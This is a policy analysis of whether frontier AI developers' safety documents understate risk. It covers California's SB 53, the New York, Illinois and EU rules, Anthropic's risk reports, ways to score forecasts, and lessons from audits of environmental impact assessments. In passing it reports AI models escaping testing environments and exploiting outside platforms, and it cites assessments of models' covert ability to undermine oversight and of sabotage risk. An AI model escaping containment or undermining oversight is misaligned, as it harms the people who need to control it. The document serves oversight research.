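# Are AI developers' risk assessments too optimistic, and how could regulators find out?

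## AI developers' safety documents and who receives them

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write most of the documents that describe how dangerous those models are. Before a release, a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind tests the model for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then decides what protections to add and publishes an account of the results. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require parts of this practice.

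These accounts contain forecasts that later events could show to be right or wrong, such as that a model will give an attacker little extra help or that a filter will keep working. A developer has commercial reasons to hope for reassuring answers. Whether its forecasts are too reassuring on average is an empirical question, and answering it requires first knowing what developers write down and who gets to read it.

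### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, accompanies the release of a single model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the results, and the safeguards the developer added, which are measures meant to prevent harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests.

A *safety framework* contains the rules underlying the cards. The developer writes it ahead of any particular model and sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it says it will take further precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

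A *company-wide risk report* covers all the models a developer offers to the public on a given date, and sometimes unreleased ones too. It combines the evidence into an overall judgement of risk. The term "safety document" covers all of these documents and the summaries that the new laws require.

A developer's own staff write its safety documents, and their conclusions affect whether the model goes on sale, whether employees may use it first, and how much the company must spend on protection. Anthropic has conceded that this can distort the findings. Williams and Freund report that one of the company's reasons for rewriting its framework in 2026 was that reaching a threshold under the old version could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is a fair reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't show that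 anyone skewed a result.

### California's "trust but verify" law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The law applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

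California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it picks. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

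This design is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the bill cites as one of its foundations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law. AI changes so fast that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. The state therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims.

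SB 53 seems to provide few ways to check what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to demand the test data behind a summary or to test a model itself. The bill also "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so a developer could apparently comply with a summary containing no probability and no date. Verification mostly depends on incidents coming to light and on employees speaking up. The law protects employees who do so from retaliation.

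The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is sensible, since developers wouldn't write candid forecasts if they could be sued for honest mistakes. But it means a developer breaks no rule if its estimates are honest and look reasonable, even if they all err in the same direction.

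### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's text. As of December 2026 neither law is yet in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives unpublished risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The European Commission's AI Office |
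| Outside check on the developer | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | AI Office may evaluate models itself |

The New York and California duties on frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, and the law firm commentary Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats them as fully so. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail". Two other differences matter more for checking forecasts. A New York developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the new office's agreement, while a California developer only has to give notice. The New York office can also make rules, including additional reporting requirements that it thinks would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this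 power to ask developers to report back on their earlier predictions, although the Act's examples are of other things, such as information after an incident.

Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as the feature that neither other state has. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

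The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors considerable independence and access. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The state gets a redacted copy of the audit report. However, the auditor examines compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework and reporting duties. An auditor can therefore correctly report that a developer assessed the risk of a cyberattack, summarised the assessment and followed its own procedure, even if the risk estimate is badly wrong.

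The same section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might be able to examine an estimate's accuracy under that ban. However, the ban has the same good-faith exemption as California's law. The requirement that developers supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form may turn out to be more useful. It is expressly meant to help others verify claims about models, and it would at least make the forecasts easier to collect.

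Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the European Union, where developers' safety documents go to the regulator first, with California, where the main risk disclosures appear on the company's website. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to show compliance, sets out the detailed requirements. A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office can also request further documents and run its own evaluation of a model, a power SB 53 gives no one in California.

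### Proposals in Sacramento, pressure from Washington

California may soon ask for more than summaries. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The agency recommends that the state take over setting baseline safety standards from companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

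These recommendations need legislation. The governor has already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Common standards would help with the problem the Assembly analysis identified, because a state that sets them could also require developers to state their forecasts in comparable terms. The announcement does not propose that requirement or mention checking past assessments. There is also a case for going slowly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which was published a month earlier and compares the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

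Congress could override much of this, and SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. The National Law Review noted that President Trump issued an executive order targeting state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act. The administration prefers comprehensive federal legislation to what it regards as a patchwork of state laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes New York's law as in tension with that aim. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early December 2026 no Act of Congress had displaced the three state laws.

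### Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest scheme is voluntary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 24 February 2026, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and the internal models that Anthropic thinks pose significant extra risk. Those internal models must include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

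For each *threat model*, a specific way a model might cause catastrophe, the report describes the evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, then the safeguards, then the risk that Anthropic believes remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models already pose.

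Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. A model currently counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete text and publish their comments, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic sends them the report at about the same time as it goes to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments therefore usually arrive after the chief executive has approved the report.

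Williams and Freund came to view the new policy fairly favourably, mainly because it adds transparency. But they warn that until there is stronger outside review, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". They also regret that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not provide adequate protections.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable rulebooks, called the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework, and report mainly model by model, in system cards and model cards. In March 2026 Williams and Freund could find no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way Anthropic had promised. Forecasts are easier to check in periodic risk reports, because each edition covers the same few threats and a reader can compare them. System cards contain many narrow claims about a model that its developer may replace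 within months. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's reports are broadly similar in content to the quarterly summaries SB 53 requires. OpenAI and Google presumably already send California something similar, which outsiders can't read.

### Looking back at earlier forecasts

None of the three state laws requires a developer, an auditor or an agency to compare last year's risk assessment with what happened. Developers must review their frameworks every year, but that means updating the procedure. They must also review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, before there are any results to compare. Europe's Code of Practice comes somewhat closer, because a signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The result is a new assessment, without a score for the old one or a tally of how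 often, and in which direction, the company has had to revise.

Anthropic's policy has a section on reviewing past risk reports. The company must disclose where its safeguards departed from what the previous report described and where it missed its published safety goals. It must also consider whether decisions made between reports to use new models internally still look reasonable given new information. This last requirement makes the company re-examine its earlier judgments, but only on decisions that no report had covered. The section does not require the company to check whether the previous report's estimates of risk were too low. The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

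The same large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services both their assessments of internal risk and their reports of serious incidents. The office will therefore hold some of the material needed to check the assessments against what happened, but SB 53 does not require it to do so. Its first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, will cover only incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers will not be able to match an incident to the company that had judged it unlikely.

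## What counts as a forecast, and what makes it optimistic

A *forecast* is a claim in a safety document that later events could show to be right or wrong. Many sentences in a risk assessment are not forecasts, such as those that describe a test the developer ran or argue that a model's benefits justify its risks. California's Office of Emergency Services would have to identify the forecasts before it could compare assessments with incidents.

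### Four kinds of forecast

*Capability forecasts* concern what a model can do. They are forecasts, even when they look like reports of test results, because the developer tests a model for a limited time and then draws a conclusion about what anyone will be able to get it to do later. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) points out that tests establish a minimum for a model's abilities, not a maximum. One capability forecast, in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, is that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to undermine the company's oversight without anyone noticing.

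*Safeguard forecasts* predict how well a protection will work. In its August report, Anthropic also says that catastrophic harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) is "likely to be mitigated". Such forecasts usually assume that the safeguard is switched on, which isn't always true. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

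*Threshold forecasts* are predictions of when a model will reach one of the thresholds in its developer's framework. They can be scored against the developer's announcement that a model has reached the threshold, but the developer may have changed the threshold since making the forecast. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A fair score would use the threshold as defined when the company made the forecast.

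*Harm forecasts* estimate how likely serious damage is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Developers mostly base their harm forecasts on forecasts about capabilities and safeguards. They argue that serious harm is unlikely because the model lacks some ability or because a safeguard would stop it. The chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers capabilities, mitigations, overall risk and the outlook, in that order. If a capability or safeguard forecast is wrong, people will probably find out well before any catastrophe.

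### Making "risk is low" checkable

Most of these forecasts use words rather than numbers. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' safety frameworks as they stood in March 2025 and found that none provided for assigning probabilities. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes numerical estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure.

Anthropic's August report grades its claims from "somewhat unlikely" through "unlikely" to "very unlikely". This allows a weak check, since "very unlikely" events should happen less often than "somewhat unlikely" ones. But if two out of ten "somewhat unlikely" events occurred, nobody could tell whether the company had been too reassuring.

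Suppose a developer writes: "The risk that criminals will use this model for cyberattacks is low." (The example is invented.) Almost nothing that happened afterwards would clearly contradict this. A version that somebody could resolve might read:

> We estimate a 10% probability that, during 2027, criminals will use this model in at least one attack that causes losses above $1 million. An independent auditor will decide by 31 March 2028 whether this happened, using our records of suspended accounts and insurers' records of claims.

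The rewritten claim has a quantity, a date and a source of outcome data, but it still needs a rule for awkward cases, such as an attacker who used three different models. However the claim is worded, the auditor can only count attacks that somebody traced to the model. If most go untraced, the forecast will look better than it was.

Two risk estimates can seem to contradict each other if their dates and scope are left out. Evan Hubinger, one of two internal reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, has put the chance of AI killing humans in the coming ten years above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This is compatible with the report's "very low" rating, because the rating covered only Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, while Hubinger's estimate covers AI built by anyone over the ten years.

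A regulator must also choose which version of a forecast to score, since developers revise their forecasts. Research on construction costs faces the same choice. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) used the estimate available when officials decided to build, because later estimates could not have informed the decision. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) emphasises that this choice can change the result a great deal, and it is often hard to say when a decision became irrevocable. For an AI model, the natural choice is the last assessment before release, or before employees start using the model if the forecast concerns internal use.

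### Optimism as an average error

Optimism, as used here, is error that runs on average towards less risk than later events show. Suppose a regulator has *n* forecasts that have all resolved. For each one, let *f* be the probability or amount of harm that the developer forecast, and let *o* be what happened. For a yes-or-no event, *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Then:

optimism = [sum of (*o* − *f*)] ÷ *n*

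A positive result means that things went worse than the developer forecast. A negative result means that the developer was too gloomy.

The sign of the error has to mean the same thing for every forecast. If a developer expects a filter to stop 95% of attacks, the regulator should record this as a forecast failure rate of 5%. For a threshold forecast, the error is the number of months by which the model reached the threshold earlier than forecast. The regulator should average errors in months separately from errors in probabilities.

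The *observed-to-expected ratio* uses the same numbers:

observed-to-expected ratio = (sum of *o*) ÷ (sum of *f*)

Suppose a developer gives each of 20 safeguards a 10% chance of failing within six months, so the expected number of failures is two. If five fail, the ratio of actual to expected failures is 2.5, and the average error is (5 − 2) ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. The ratio is more informative when the probabilities are small. A developer that forecasts 0.1% when the true rate is 1% has an average error of only 0.9 percentage points, but it has understated the risk tenfold.

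Chance alone can push the ratio above 1. If the 10% figures were exactly right and the safeguards failed independently of each other, three or more failures would still occur about 32% of the time, and five or more about 4% of the time. So three failures would be weak evidence of optimism, and five would be fairly strong evidence.

Forecasts can be inaccurate without being optimistic. If a developer predicts ten successful attacks on its filter every quarter, then sees two in one quarter and eighteen in the next, its errors are large but average zero.

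Overconfidence also differs from optimism. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) treats it as an error about precision, in which people give ranges that are too narrow. An overconfident forecaster can be wrong equally often in both directions. Suppose events the forecaster rates at 95% happen 80% of the time, and events rated at 5% happen 20% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. But developers rarely make both sorts of forecast. Nearly all their claims about catastrophe put the probability close to zero, so a merely overconfident developer would have the same record as an optimistic one. A regulator could tell the two apart only by also collecting forecasts of likely events.

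A risk that nobody listed doesn't enter the formula, because it has no *f*. Such omissions seem to be common. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways that people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Collman and colleagues give the example of highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of the commitments in its March 2025 framework because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. The August 2026 report handles omissions better in one respect, because in it the company explicitly claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". A serious misalignment incident of an unlisted type would contradict that claim. For developers that make no such claim, a regulator would have to count unlisted harms separately.

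### Three possible causes

The definition of optimism does not depend on motive. In his *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, distinguishes two explanations for understated risk. Planners may deceive themselves or deliberately deceive others, and the forecast is equally wrong in both cases. Statisticians have added a third explanation that involves no deception.

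Kahneman and Tversky called the self-deceiving kind the *planning fallacy*. They argued that people rely too much on evidence about the case at hand and too little on evidence about how similar cases turned out. A planner imagines the steps by which a building will go up on time, but the plan works only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but it may be quite likely that at least one will happen. If a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% probability, it will fail about 40% of the time. The same problem affects a safeguard with many parts that all have to work.

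They noted that the error often occurs even when planners are penalized for underestimating. Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it, just as knowing about an optical illusion doesn't make it disappear. They also thought that detailed knowledge of a case makes the error worse by obscuring what the case has in common with others. If this is right, a developer's own experts are especially prone to the fallacy because they know the most about the model.

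*Strategic misrepresentation* means understating cost or risk on purpose to win approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest mistakes should scatter around zero and shrink as forecasters learn. They found neither pattern in a sample of 258 transport projects and concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they acknowledged that this was not final proof. Planners had also told an earlier researcher, Martin Wachs, that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) quotes an engineer's explanation for low estimates: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

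Kahneman and Dan Lovallo at first disagreed with Flyvbjerg, replying that experts can't be relied on to learn from their mistakes, so an error can persist without being deliberate. After further discussion, Kahneman and Flyvbjerg agreed that both unintended error and deliberate distortion occur, and that distortion tends to dominate when stakes and organisational pressure are high, as they are when a developer releases a frontier model. The argument about failing to learn is weak for AI so far, because the first safety framework dates only from 2023 and forecasters have had few results to learn from.

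*Selection* can produce optimism even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose a hundred projects are equally good, but random errors in the estimates make some look better than they are and others worse. If officials build the ten that look best, those ten will turn out worse than estimated. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved a general version of this in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. If errors in forecasting payoff average zero across all candidate projects, and a higher forecast makes approval more likely, then the forecasts for approved projects are too high on average. An overestimate of payoff corresponds to an underestimate of risk.

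The effect can be large. Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated choosing the best 100 of 461 real Swedish transport proposals. When the random errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects' cost overruns and benefit shortfalls averaged around 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, they averaged around 30%. This result undermines the claim that honest errors must scatter around zero. It doesn't show that the planners were honest, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that substantial evidence of deliberate deception exists.

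In AI, the selected cases are the models that developers release. The effect of selection depends on how often developers hold a model back because of a worrying estimate. If they release nearly everything, the effect should be small.

The three causes would leave different traces in the data:

| Where to look | Planning fallacy | Strategic misrepresentation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's private estimates for released models | About as reassuring as the published ones | More worrying than the published ones | The same as the published ones |
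| Estimates for models held back as too risky | Risk still understated | Risk understated less, as no release depended on it | Risk overstated on average |
| Effect of higher commercial stakes | Little change | More optimism | No change unless the standard for release also changes |
| Effect of a stricter standard for release | Little change | More optimism, if passing becomes harder | More optimism |

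The entry is "overstated" because if estimates are right on average over all models and too low for the released ones, they must be too high for the rest. A regulator could look for this pattern wherever a company's reports cover unreleased models, but it could compare only forecasts about capability and internal use, because the public can't misuse a model that stays inside the company.

Eliasson and Fosgerau derived another test that needs only the approved cases. If the forecast equals the true payoff plus random noise, selection implies that the error is smaller among projects with higher true payoffs. They also showed that a stricter standard increases the apparent bias even as it improves the average quality of approved projects. A regulator that tightened its release rules could therefore make forecasts look more optimistic while the released models became safer, and this change in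 forecasts would not be evidence of cheating.

### Motives to overstate risk

Developers also have reasons to make their models sound dangerous. A dangerous model is usually a powerful one, so a warning can also serve as advertising. Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased "Model 2" that appears to be stronger than the company's best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

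Large developers might also exaggerate risk to encourage rules they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. This motive would probably affect predictions about future AI more than ratings of a company's current products, because a company that wants strict rules for everyone still wants permission to sell its own products.

The third motive is liability. A company selling shares has reason to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, because they may sue if it conceals a risk. In its filings for a public offering, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The warning sounds much grimmer than "low", but it is only that these things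 could happen, with no probability given, so no outcome could show it to be exaggerated.

Investor documents don't always err towards caution either. When the company that owned the Channel tunnel raised money in 1987, its prospectus suggested a 10% allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

These motives make it harder to predict the direction of error from incentives alone. They seem weakest for the statements that matter most to a regulator, the harm forecasts a developer uses to justify releasing a particular model. A worrying forecast in that setting may mean delay or expensive safeguards.

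### The argument for presuming optimism

With few resolved forecasts in AI, a regulator has to start from some presumption. The case for presuming optimism goes as follows:

1. In other fields, sponsors who assessed their own projects have erred in their own favour.
2. AI developers face similar incentives.
3. Nothing in the developers' process offsets those incentives.
4. Therefore, until the evidence shows otherwise, regulators should presume that developers' forecasts understate risk.

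Even if all three premises are true, the argument supports only a direction of error. It gives no figure for the size.

Premise 1 would be false if follow-up studies found that sponsors' errors averaged roughly zero or tended towards caution. Predictions too vague to score, a familiar problem in environmental assessments, would not count for or against it. The premise would also lose much of its relevance if independent assessors made the same errors about the same projects, because the sponsor's interest would then not be the cause. If selection explained all the optimism, sponsors would not be at fault, but a regulator should still expect the estimate for an approved project to be too low.

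Collman and colleagues defend premise 2. They argue that an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether AI companies should exist at all, so companies have strong reasons not to produce one. They also believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, and readers who disagree will find the argument less compelling. AI development also differs from construction. Officials rarely abandon a half-built tunnel because it is over budget, so its promoters lose little when the true cost emerges, whereas an AI developer has to keep selling new models to customers who remember the last one.

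The best evidence against premise 2 would be developers acting against their commercial interest. For example, they might report that a model has reached a threshold as readily when this triggers costly precautions as when it triggers none. Or they might give commercially important models risk estimates no lower than those for minor models with similar test results.

Premise 3 is too strong if taken literally, because some checks exist. Anthropic has internal reviewers, and it published an outside review alongside its 2025 sabotage report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the company's February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could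 also have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Review also risks becoming a formality. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss "paper safety", the safety engineering term for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They object that AI safety cases treat a model as safe to deploy because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end of development. In aerospace, the argument depends on engineering decisions made throughout development.

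A critical review therefore doesn't refute premise 3 by itself. METR found that the evidence was insufficient, which leaves open whether the risk was higher than Anthropic thought. The premise would be false if records showed that reviewers' objections regularly led developers to raise their estimates before publishing them, and that the published estimates had an average error close to zero. Checking this would require the drafts from before and after each review, and the outcomes.

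## What follow-up studies of environmental assessments found

Environmental impact assessments offer a way to test whether sponsors err in their own favour when they assess their own projects. These assessments predict what a road, mine or power station would do to its surroundings, and officials read them before deciding whether to allow the project. *An evaluation of ecological impact assessment in England* (Drayson, 2012) reports that the United States introduced the procedure in 1969 and that about 200 countries now use it. In England, the developer usually hires and pays a consultancy to survey the site, predict the impacts, propose *mitigation* (measures to prevent or reduce harm, much like an AI developer's safeguards) and write a report for the planning authority. The developer may also own the consultancy, as the energy company E.ON did. In the United States, a federal agency is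 formally responsible for the report.

A follow-up study compares the predictions in an assessment with what happened after approval. *Impact Assessments as Policy and Learning Instrument* (Teigland, 2000), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, estimates that assessments worldwide probably contain several hundred thousand predictions. Hardly anyone has checked them. Buckley, who carried out the first nationwide audit in Australia, found only five studies from before 1990 that had tested accuracy in more than one project.

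### Predictions that nobody can check

Early auditors found surprisingly few predictions they could check. Teigland describes a detailed study by Bisset of four large UK developments, in which only 9.7% of 791 predictions were testable. Buckley audited about 1,000 Australian projects and found that just 1.9% had any testable predictions. Of several thousand individual predictions, 3% had monitored outcomes, and Buckley could compare forecast with outcome in only 18% of those, or roughly one prediction in 185 overall.

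Vague wording can also inflate an assessment's accuracy score. A 1987 American audit covered 239 impacts forecast in 29 environmental impact statements. Only 30% of the impacts were close to the forecast without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was too vague to contradict easily. An auditor who gives credit for vague forecasts would therefore report nearly twice as many successes as one who doesn't.

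The most useful figures come from Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. They visited the sites of 28 UK projects that had received planning permission, interviewed people and read the records. They extracted 865 predictions and were able to audit 488 (56%), judging 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing.

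The published accuracy rate is 79%, but it depends on what one does with the 377 predictions that nobody could audit:

| Treatment of the 377 unauditable predictions | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 383 ÷ 488 | 78.5% |
| Count them all as failures | 383 ÷ 865 | 44.3% |
| Count them all as successes | (383 + 377) ÷ 865 | 87.9% |

Leaving out the predictions that could not be checked assumes that they were about as good as the rest. This is doubtful, because consultants may write most vaguely where they know least, and a developer that expects bad results has little reason to measure them. Both reasons are guesses, but both suggest that the true rate is below 79%.

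Counting every prediction that could not be checked as a failure is too harsh if the aim is to measure foresight. A consultant may have predicted the noise from a road accurately, but nobody measured it. The 44% figure is still a reasonable measure of how many predictions a planning authority could later confirm. A fairer scoring rule would count vague wording against the forecaster and missing data against whoever was supposed to collect them.

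Missing data are not inevitable. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, examined six projects in Western Australia with a total of 340 predictions. He could tell whether a related impact had occurred for 82% of them. This is easier than judging whether a prediction was accurate, but the share is still far higher than Buckley managed for Australia as a whole.

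### Which way the errors ran

An accuracy rate doesn't show whether forecasts were too optimistic, because it leaves out the direction of the errors. The American audit sorted forecasts only by how close they came to the actual outcomes, and the headline figures for the UK have the same limitation.

An earlier draft of the UK study, which Teigland quotes, gives a partial answer. The assessments had described 62% of the predicted impacts as certain and another 15% as highly probable, and this confidence was justified in around half of cases. In 20% of the auditable predictions with a stated probability, the assessment had called an impact unlikely and it happened. Those errors were clearly optimistic. But to tell whether the errors were optimistic on average, we would also need to know how many harmful impacts the consultants had called certain that never happened. There could have been many,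 given how much of the confidence was misplaced.

Buckley's results are more suggestive. The errors ranged from 0.05% to more than 30 times the predicted value, and predictions were significantly less accurate when the impact was worse than expected than when it was as expected or milder. If bad surprises are larger than good ones, forecasts can be optimistic on average even when most of them are cautious. As an invented example, if damage is 10% below forecast at six sites and 50% above forecast at four, it averages 14% above forecast, even though most of the forecasts were too pessimistic. However, Buckley's comparison is slightly unfair. The "as expected or milder" group includes the predictions that were exactly right, so it would look more accurate even if good and bad surprises were the same size.

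*Prediksjoner, usikkerhet og etterprøvbarhet i fagutredninger og konsekvensutredninger* (Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad, 2003) compared Norwegian forecasts with later measurements in three fields. Of 15 transport measurements, 12 were within 30% of the forecast, but only four were within 10%. All three air pollution results fell inside the predicted range. The single groundwater result, from the Gardermoen development near Oslo, went far beyond what the assessment had predicted. The transport figures give only the size of the errors, so groundwater is the only case where the direction of the error is clear. That forecast was too optimistic, but one case is not enough to establish a tendency.

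The Western Australian studies are fairly reassuring. *Environmental auditing* (Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders, 1992) examined artificial waterways and found encouraging results for both the accuracy of predictions and compliance with permit conditions, although missing monitoring data prevented many of the checks. Morrison-Saunders worked from the impacts as well as from the predictions. Of the 75 impacts he recorded, the assessments had predicted 57% accurately and 29% inaccurately, and had not expected the remaining 14%. Again, these figures don't show whether the errors were optimistic overall. Even the unexpected impacts can't all be counted as optimism, since some of the 75 were benefits.

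In his data, no impact occurred for about 150 of the 340 predictions, and in roughly a third of these cases somebody had taken action that prevented it. An auditor who only compared forecasts with outcomes could record those cases as false alarms. This would make the forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, and could offset real optimism in other predictions when the results were averaged.

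A recent British case had similarly mixed results. In the first two and a half years of building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, the workforce was slightly larger than forecast and lorry traffic stayed well within its limits. But workers concentrated in private rented housing in the town of Bridgwater much more than the developer had predicted, and some parked in nearby villages, which nobody had foreseen. There was no public monitoring information on the natural environment, so outsiders could not check the forecasts for it.

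EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says the few verification studies found that over- and under-prediction are both common. This seems right for the broad audits. Those audits give at most weak support to the premise that sponsors err in their own favour, partly because so few of them recorded the direction of error.

### Mines that relied on mitigation

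The evidence is much stronger for American metal mines. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) compared the predictions in published impact statements for 25 mines with later measurements of pollution in streams and groundwater. At 19 of the mines (76%), mining had pushed pollution above a legal standard.

Most of the statements contained two forecasts, one of what could happen without mitigation and one of what would happen with it. Kuipers and Maest could therefore see where the reasoning went wrong:

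| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining caused a breach of standards | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of those, mines that forecast low impact without mitigation | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Of those, mines that forecast low impact with mitigation | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

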